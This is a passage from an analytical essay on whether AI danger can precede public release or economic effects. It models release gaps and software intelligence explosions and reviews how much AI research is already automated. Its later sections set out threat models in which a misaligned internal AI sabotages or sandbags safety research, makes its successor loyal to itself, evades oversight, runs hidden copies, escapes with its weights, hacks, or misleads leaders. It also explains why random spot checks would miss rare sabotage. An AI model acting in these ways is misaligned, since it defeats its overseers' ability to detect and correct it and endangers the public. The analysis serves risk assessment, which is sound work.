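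AI models can also improve a lot in a few months. Researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months and the public model is *g* months behind the internal one, the internal model can handle tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long. With a doubling time of four months, which is close to recent estimates, a six-month gap gives a factor of about 2.8.

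| Release gap | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

The calculation assumes smooth progress and a developer that always has a newer model in use, so the figures are rough. They show why a constant release gap is less reassuring as progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, companies would have to halve their release gaps to keep the capability difference between their internal and released models the same.

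In a more dramatic forecast, *Model access for third parties* guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and that the research advantage this gives insiders could grow from a factor of 2 to 60. With a six-month lag, a factor of 60 requires AI's usefulness for research to double about once a month, much faster than any trend so far. The forecast therefore depends on AI research accelerating itself, not just on the lag.

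A factor of 2.8 matters only if it takes a model past a dangerous threshold. Suppose a decisive ability requires completing tasks 100 times as long as the best internal model can manage today. If that length doubles every four months, internal models reach the ability in about 27 months, whether the release gap is one month or six. A longer gap doesn't make the ability arrive sooner unless the internal models speed up research in the meantime, but it does give the developer more time with sole access to the system once the ability exists.

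The sceptic also overlooks the overlap between models. Short gaps before release limit how long each model stays confined, but a developer can still have one in use at all times. If it starts using a new model every two months and releases each one three months later, it always has at least one confined model, and has one and a half on average. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at its recent pace even a three-month gap could be enough to keep a confined model in use continuously.

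Release doesn't immediately produce a measurable economic effect. A model released after three months has customers, so it is no longer confined to its developer, but growth figures may not change until long afterwards. Competition therefore weakens the claim about danger before release much more than the claim about danger before a demanding economic milestone.

Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test it, and their findings are often good evidence about its unreleased successor. The shorter the time models stay inside the developer before release, the less the successor is likely to differ from the model the researchers tested.

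### Holding a model back for safety

When a developer keeps a model from the public, outsiders can't use it to break into computers or get help with weapons. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms of this kind. The developer also gains time to improve its safeguards and can withdraw the model without cutting off customers.

Most of these benefits concern misuse by outsiders. They don't reduce the danger from the model itself if it is misaligned and staff are using it for research. Suppose a model is ready for sale in January, but its developer delays release until July to improve the safeguards on the public version. If staff use it throughout, it spends six more months as a confined system. More of the company's chips may also be available for internal work, since the model has no customers to serve.

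*Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, argues that keeping models internal also harms society. A large gap between public and internal models makes it more likely that capabilities will advance faster than people can understand and respond to them. It also concentrates power in the companies with the best models and deprives outsiders of AI that could help with safety research or coordination between governments. These harms are greatest for models that outsiders could use to protect themselves. They matter less if the model would mainly help attackers, or if nobody can yet control it.

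A developer can avoid much of the problem by restricting its own use of a model as well. OpenAI did this when it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August, and when it withdrew the mathematics model from its staff earlier in the year. Unlike a delayed launch, such restrictions slow the company's research as well as its sales. An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer called the mathematics model "well loved" and said its withdrawal reduced "internal acceleration".

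It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved its release. If they stopped, the decision reduced the danger both inside and outside the company. If they continued, the decision made customers safer but lengthened the time the model worked where only OpenAI could observe it.

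## Automated AI research inside a company

An AI model that speeds up AI research can help build a model that is better at it, which may speed up the research again. This loop needs chips, electricity and ideas, but no customers. It could make a company's internal system far more capable than anything on sale, or it could stall after a few rounds.

### How the loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a company whose AI systems can do every task in AI research, and they hold its stock of chips constant to see what better software could achieve alone. The systems propose ideas, write code and run experiments, some of which produce a better training method, cleaner data or a way to run the model with less computing. The company can then run more copies of the model on the same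 chips, or use the saved computing for a more capable model. Either way, it does more research the next month. If progress keeps accelerating without extra chips, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion.

A company could have a very large number of AI researchers from the start, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. In 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. The first systems able to do all the research may be much less efficient. If a copy has to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

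Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas are found first, so each further doubling takes more papers than the last. The table extends two versions of the example to a fourth doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months taken |
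|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In both versions, each doubling requires more papers than the last. If the number needed triples each time, the growing workforce can't keep up and progress slows. If it doubles, the workforce just keeps pace, and every round takes two months. If it rises by only half, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and infinitely many rounds would fit into eight months. That is impossible in reality because some physical limit must eventually stop the improvement, but nobody knows how far above the first such systems that limit lies.

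### The formula

Economists have a standard formula for research of this kind, which goes back to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. In slightly different notation it is

g = k·R^λ·A^(−β)

*A* is software efficiency, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *R* is research effort, the combined work of all the researchers, and *k* is a constant that sets the scale.

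The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts growth by 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

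While people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research. Putting *R* = *cA* into the formula, where *c* stands for the chips, gives

g = k·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that speeds up.

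Small differences in *r* greatly change how much AI improves in a year. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If *r* is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. They compare that, very roughly, with the present yearly improvement of the best AI systems, which includes the gains from more and better chips. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

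### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio *r* can be estimated before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

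They then adjust these figures. The estimate for image recognition counts only reductions in the computing power needed for training. They think other improvements that multiply those gains, such as better fine-tuning, could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by a similar factor. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the historical progress took place while computing power was growing fast, and that growth may have caused some of it. For a company whose supply of chips stays fixed, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under these conditions.

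Epoch AI is more cautious and doesn't regard much the same data as strong evidence that software alone could sustain an acceleration. It gives most weight to Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from each innovation, and estimates *r* there at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For each of the other kinds of software, it had only one average growth rate.

Much of the difference comes from Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments, which have little direct measurement behind them. Epoch's caution is fair given the data, but it is not a reason to expect a low *r*, because a chess program is a doubtful stand-in for a program that does research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. As the title suggests, more argument over the same few numbers is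 unlikely to resolve it.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The formula with *R* = *cA* assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the work left to people limits how fast the research can go. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A 100-day project then takes 28 days, 8 for the faster work and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

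| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times overall | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

Making the AI ten times faster again speeds up the whole project relatively little when AI does 80% of the work, but more than fivefold when it does 99%. In the 80% case, the project can go somewhat faster than this calculation allows, because staff who no longer write code can move to the remaining 20%. But some of that work, such as deciding which experiment to run, won't go five times as fast with five people as with one.

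*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this limit into the theory. The standard formula counts all research effort in the same units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

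Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing over more tasks without adding automated labour. A lasting acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, so each has its own version of *r* with a threshold of 1.

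Tadepalli estimated the return on capability by combining METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimate was 3.45, well above the threshold, but the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimated return on efficiency was 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that sampled each input according to its uncertainty, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The rate was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

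The 49% isn't a forecast, because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training require. The more durable lesson is that acceleration doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last human task, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks quickly enough. An observer who waits for a developer to announce that AI does all of its research could therefore miss the acceleration.

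### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers and no spare chips would have a very long backlog of experiments. Barnett and Erdil therefore doubt that automated research could accelerate for long. The argument depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, a company can substitute more thinking for scarce computing. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits how much extra thinking can achieve.

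Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how far the companies shifted from people to chips in response is a clue to how well one replaces the other. By this measure σ was 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes and the queue for computing need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

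Their other estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, so that β is negative. Human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion, which the two find fairly implausible.

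Neither result is strong evidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that in each one the developer used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true one stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

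It is not yet clear how large an experiment must be. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu note, however, that better algorithms also let a company get more out of its largest model, so the number of experiments it can run at that size stays the same.

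There is some evidence that efficiency gains depend on model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others finding that the efficiency of the first phase of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best new methods work only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed number of chips would use up the available gains faster than the historical record suggests.

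Training time would also slow progress, since the largest training runs take months. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency lets it finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. They think this bottleneck would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. That seems right for training time, because a company can shorten a run by training a smaller model, but a shortage of experiments is harder to make up for.

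### How much of the research AI does now

By the middle of 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article adds that human review had become the bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of research it does, and other estimates of its effect get smaller as they get closer to measuring the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code Anthropic merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about four times. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think even the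 fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them is good reason to agree. The effect on the overall pace of research must be even smaller, because the experiments still have to run.

At OpenAI, the share of research computing devoted to running coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The figure measures how much OpenAI's researchers use the models, not how much they benefit. OpenAI gave one example of a benefit that month, when it announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this example.

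Public tests point to rapid progress on well-defined work. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which AI agents beat skilled people at tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible.

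Choosing what to work on is harder to score. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, and Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But this compared single decisions, and a research project is a long chain of them, in which an early mistake can spoil all the later work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question and write a paper, with no access to the original work. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

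The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the papers were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both projects stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

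Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The models are also already out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates High for AI self-improvement. Still, the failures were plain enough that biased grading is unlikely to explain them, and they fit the evidence from inside the companies, where AI has taken over much of the work that people can check quickly but much less of the judgement about what is worth doing. Developers are probably still in the upper rows of the Amdahl's law table, where faster models bring limited gains.

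### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the loop is today. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and ask how much each extra point must add to research for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold from past trends. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has brought roughly one doubling of efficiency. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, with no new staff or chips. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, which is the threshold they give. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one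 point more than Opus 4.7.

The actual gain in speed seems to be less than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If researchers now work four times as fast, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

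The 9% estimate may be too low, because it is an average over more than a year and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. It also rests on a survey that probably overstates the gain, which would make it too high. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already past it. But research effort has probably grown faster too, given how much more computing OpenAI's researchers now use to run models, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation is useful for showing which numbers developers would have to disclose, but the numbers now available don't settle whether the loop is past the threshold.

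A developer that watches only the speed of its research could raise the alarm late or for the wrong reason. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. An epidemic with a reproduction number just above 1 looks harmless for several generations, and AI research can likewise pass this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Research can also move quickly while still below the threshold, for instance because the company has bought many chips.

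### Which comes first, outside revenue or full automation

So far, AI companies have partly automated their own research while their revenue from outside customers has grown large. The models that write code for Anthropic's engineers also write it for paying customers, and The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub. This pattern supports Christiano's expectation that useful AI would earn money well before it became extremely powerful, and it is evidence against any version of the claim in which a catastrophe is the first sign of automated research.

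The last stage could be different, because the loop depends on a narrower set of skills than the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues separate the ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output, and their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration includes only the first. A system could be very good at redesigning training methods and still be of little use to a hospital or a building firm. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably show up in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A system that improved only in those areas might be good at finding flaws in other companies' software but poor at persuading people, so the acceleration would not bring every dangerous ability. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that narrow progress could lead to broader abilities, for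 example if it produced a method for learning from far fewer examples.

A company in this position would not need the system itself to earn money. The loop can run on a fixed set of chips without new funding. If the company wants more chips, it can pay for them by selling weaker models or raising money from investors, who already fund much of AI developers' spending because of the returns they expect. Ho and Whitfill argue that if companies focus on automating AI research instead of making products for the wider economy, progress could speed up rapidly before most of the world knows about it.

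Amdahl's law implies that automating the last part of the research can produce most of the speedup, which leaves outsiders less warning. If a company's AI does 90% of the research a hundred times faster than people could, and people do the rest, the research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. If the next model can do the remaining 10% equally fast, the research goes a hundred times as fast, provided that the company has enough chips for experiments. Outsiders would have known about the first 90% from earlier products, but nobody outside the company would have used the model that caused the jump.

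How far the company could get before releasing that model depends on *r*. Suppose the release gap is three months and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. If *r* is 0.7, efficiency roughly quintuples before the release, a large lead but one that outsiders could still come to understand. If *r* is 1, it rises eightfold. If *r* is 3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 80 days, so something else would have to stop the growth first, such as a physical limit, the shortage of experiments or a decision by the company's managers. Eth and Davidson's range for a company with fixed chips, 0.5 to 2, includes the first two values but not the third. Even if *r* is 2, though, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 100 days, little more than a week after the release.

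## How a misaligned system could do irreversible harm from inside

Faster research could give a developer a very capable model that no outsider has ever used. To do irreversible harm, a misaligned model would also need access to something important, and its overseers would have to miss or tolerate what it did with that access. Researchers have proposed several threat models, which are structured guesses about how such harm could happen.

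### Distorting safety research and the next model

Developers already use AI to write training code, produce training data and evaluate models. They may soon depend on it for safety work too. In a report quoted by Stix and colleagues, Google DeepMind expects AI to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety", because people could not otherwise keep pace. A misaligned system in that job could sabotage the work or try to pass on its own aims to the next model.

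Sabotaging safety research is easier. The system can make a faulty safety method look sound, or leave out a result that would have exposed the fault. If the developer then relies on that method to train a successor, the successor may also be misaligned, though its aims won't necessarily match those of the system that sabotaged the research.

Passing on particular aims to a successor is much harder than sabotage. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about a company called OpenBrain, describes a model, Agent-4, that does most of its research properly but deliberately underperforms on the few alignment projects likely to expose it. Agent-4 also works on making its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. *AI 2027* calls this a difficult technical problem, and OpenBrain's staff failed to solve the same problem when they built Agent-4.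 Passing on aims therefore requires a system that is better than people at alignment research, while sabotage requires only enough skill to make a flaw look like an honest mistake, in a field where such mistakes are common.

Spot checks don't work well against a system that misbehaves rarely. Suppose reviewers re-examine a random 5% of its work and recognise sabotage whenever they see it. If the system distorts 50 results, the chance that all of them escape review is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it distorts ten, the chance is about 60%, and if it distorts one, it is 95%. Reviewers do better if they concentrate on the results people rely on to decide whether a model is safe to use.

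This route can succeed without the developer having any customers, but only if staff cannot follow the research and the models that monitor the system either are too weak to catch it or share its flaws. Haste makes both conditions more likely. Stix and colleagues point out that a developer has good reason to replace its research system as soon as it has a better one, which may leave too little time to test each system before it helps build the next. The developer can reverse the damage as long as it has an older model it can trust or people who can redo the work. The damage becomes irreversible once the successor is too capable for either to correct.

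Stix and colleagues also describe how a system could take this path without starting out hostile. Its developers tell it to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so they give it harder problems, more resources and more autonomy. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews, legal questions and people who try to change its objective. Getting around them helps it complete the assignment, which reinforces the habit. Over time it routinely evades oversight, and in the most extreme version it mainly seeks power. By the time someone finds out, millions of copies may be working throughout the company and its partners, and staff may find it extremely difficult to regain control.

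The reinforcement step is the most doubtful part of this story. The habit grows stronger only if the developer keeps training the system on its own work and scores the results without noticing how the system got them. A developer that freezes a model's weights before putting it to work removes that step, although the model may already have learned the habit in earlier training. The condition holds in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day using data that the previous day's version produced.

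### Copying itself or running without permission

A system might run extra copies of itself on its developer's chips, or copy its weights to machines elsewhere. Either way, the copies could work on tasks that nobody assigned or reviewed.

A hidden operation inside the company wouldn't need many chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. At that rate, a thousandth of the company's computing power could run about 4,000 copies, enough for a large secret research department. The system would need to obtain the computing time and disguise what it was for. Internal use already gives it access to chips and a plausible reason to use a lot of them. The operation would stay hidden only if the company failed to match the jobs on its machines to the people who requested them. That check is fairly simple, and once staff find the operation,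 they can switch off the machines.

AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations in early 2026 but could not have made them robust, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Escaping to outside machines requires more of the system, which has to get past the company's security, find somewhere to run and stay hidden. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to do all this. *AI 2027* adds that the team's tests show only what Agent-2 can do, not whether it would try, and that nobody knows how well its copies would fare after a few weeks.

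An escape is irreversible in that nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy. It may still not be a point of no return, because an escaped copy has only the chips it can steal or rent. The developer still has its data centres and can keep training better models, some of which could help defenders look for the copy. If progress is fast, the escaped model may be out of date within months. An escape is most dangerous if the model can already do catastrophic damage with few chips.

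People can also steal the weights. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a company can withdraw a model from sale or stop using it, but a trained model remains a target for thieves even if nobody runs it. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, a month after OpenBrain decides not to release it. Both theft and escape can happen before the developer has sold anything.

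### Acting on people and institutions outside

A confined system could also attack computers outside the company or influence the people who might stop it. To do either, it would need a connection to the outside, such as internet access or an employee who passes on what it writes. Staff can give internal models such a connection for ordinary work, as IT之家 reported of OpenAI. The company would also have to fail to notice how the system was using the connection.

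The danger from hacking depends on scale as well as skill. In *AI 2027*, top human hackers still have a slight edge over Agent-2, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and together they find weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them. Stix and colleagues suggest that a system with a firm hold on its developer's infrastructure could launch precise, large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure in many countries.

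Engineers can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack, though repairs may take a long time. The damage becomes irreversible if, for example, the attack starts a war or disables the people and equipment that could stop the system. A large attack would draw attention to its source, so a system that depended on its developer's trust would gain more by hacking inside the company, where it could quietly weaken the tools that monitor it.

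Persuasion could also begin inside the company. Stix and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could give its developer's leaders misleading strategic advice. *AI 2027* describes how leaders might come to accept such advice. OpenBrain's managers are sceptical when Agent-3 starts suggesting how to allocate resources and handle the government, but they defer to it more as its short-term advice proves good. Good short-term advice is weak evidence that the system's advice will be good when the results take years to appear, especially if it has a reason to mislead the managers on the most important decisions.

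How persuasive the system would have to be is uncertain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their plot would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many of the people it has to convince already want to believe that it is safe, which makes persuading them easier. Independent advice, from people or from models with no connection to the system, would make it much harder.

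This route doesn't require any sales either, but it needs some contact with outsiders. If government officials start using the model themselves, it is no longer confined to its developer, although a few hundred officials using it would not visibly affect economic growth.

### Insiders who use the system to take power

The danger could also come from the people who control a perfectly obedient system. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group may intend from the start to seize power, or may begin with harmless projects and gradually start using the model for its own ends. Traditional coups need many participants, any of whom may refuse or warn others. A system that can plan, hack and persuade could do much of their work.

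The group needs a system with those abilities and the authority to change its instructions or safeguards without anyone else's approval. As a small real example, Stix and colleagues cite reports from early 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer appeared to confirm the reports. An employee could also tamper with training so that later models kept a hidden loyalty to that person. Oversight fails if the people being overseen control the records of how they use the model.

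Some versions of this scenario require outside adoption. Stix and colleagues think the danger could be especially acute if the armed forces and security agencies rely heavily on AI, but the government would have to adopt it first. They also suggest that a company with a huge AI workforce could outcompete ordinary firms in almost any market it entered, but that would show up in its revenue. Only the versions that rely on hacking and persuasion could happen before the company's AI had any measurable effect on the economy.

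### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* puts several of these routes into one dated story, so readers can compare what OpenBrain has with what outsiders could measure. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The scenario is therefore an illustration, not evidence that events will go this way.

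The last column of the table combines economic news from the story with the real timetable on which BEA publishes growth figures.

| Date in the story | Inside OpenBrain | OpenBrain's best model on sale | What outside economic measures would have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, especially good at AI research | Agent-0 | Heavy spending on data centres; AI agents not yet in wide use |
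| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which makes progress on algorithms 50% faster | Agent-1 | Some workers automate routine tasks |
| Late 2026 | Newer versions of Agent-1 | Agent-1, and the cheaper Agent-1-mini | Share prices up 30% in a year; turmoil in the job market for junior programmers |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, which triples the pace | Agent-1 | Effects of Agent-1 and rival products |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which quadruples it | Agent-1 | Effects of Agent-1 and rival products |
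| July 2027 | Agent-3, after further improvement | Agent-3-mini | Hiring of new programmers almost stops; investment surges |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which speeds it up about 50 times | Agent-3-mini | The latest growth figures cover April to June, before Agent-3-mini's release |
| October 2027 | A committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini | The first growth figures for July to September come out at the end of the month |

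In October, OpenBrain risks losing control of Agent-4, a misaligned system that runs much of the company's daily work and handles its cybersecurity. The safety team has found signs of sabotage, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials must choose between stopping Agent-4 and continuing with more safeguards.

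By late 2026 in the story, AI has already visibly affected the economy. It has taken some jobs and created others, and OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, which is only about 0.1% of US output, but investors have noticed. The story therefore contradicts the claim that danger could arrive before AI of any kind has affected the economy. It fits the narrower claim that a system could become dangerous before that system itself has had any effect, because Agent-4 has no customers and had not been built when the growth figures available in September were collected.

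The public learns about Agent-4 from a whistleblower, who gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The British government might have found out earlier, because OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI security institute before deployment. But the agreement defined deployment as external only, so the institute learned nothing about the models OpenBrain kept to itself.

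In the darker of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. That is about a year after the first clear effects on jobs and share prices, but roughly when GDP growth accelerates dramatically. On its usual timetable, BEA would publish the first growth figures for October to December in late January 2028, so someone waiting for official confirmation of the acceleration would get it a few weeks too late.

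That result depends on the story's pace, which is faster than its authors' central forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, they considered 2027 only the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 they changed their forecasting model, which added a year and a half to its median forecast for when an AI could do all of a developer's coding. They still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

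A delay would affect the argument less than a slowdown. If everything happened 18 months later, the order of events and the amount of warning from the statistics would be the same. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the three months between Agent-3-mini's release and the committee's decision would become fifteen. By then, statisticians would have published several quarters of figures, and the government would have had more than a year to respond to a product better than most of OpenBrain's employees. The figures still could not reveal the dangerous model, which is a different one from Agent-3-mini.

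### Whether lasting power needs factories first

A system in a data centre depends on people for electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips. To keep power for years without their consent, it would need its own supplies of these, or institutions that reliably served its goals. Building factories and power stations takes time, and the effects on the economy would be hard to miss. A critic could therefore argue that economic effects must come before any irreversible loss of control.

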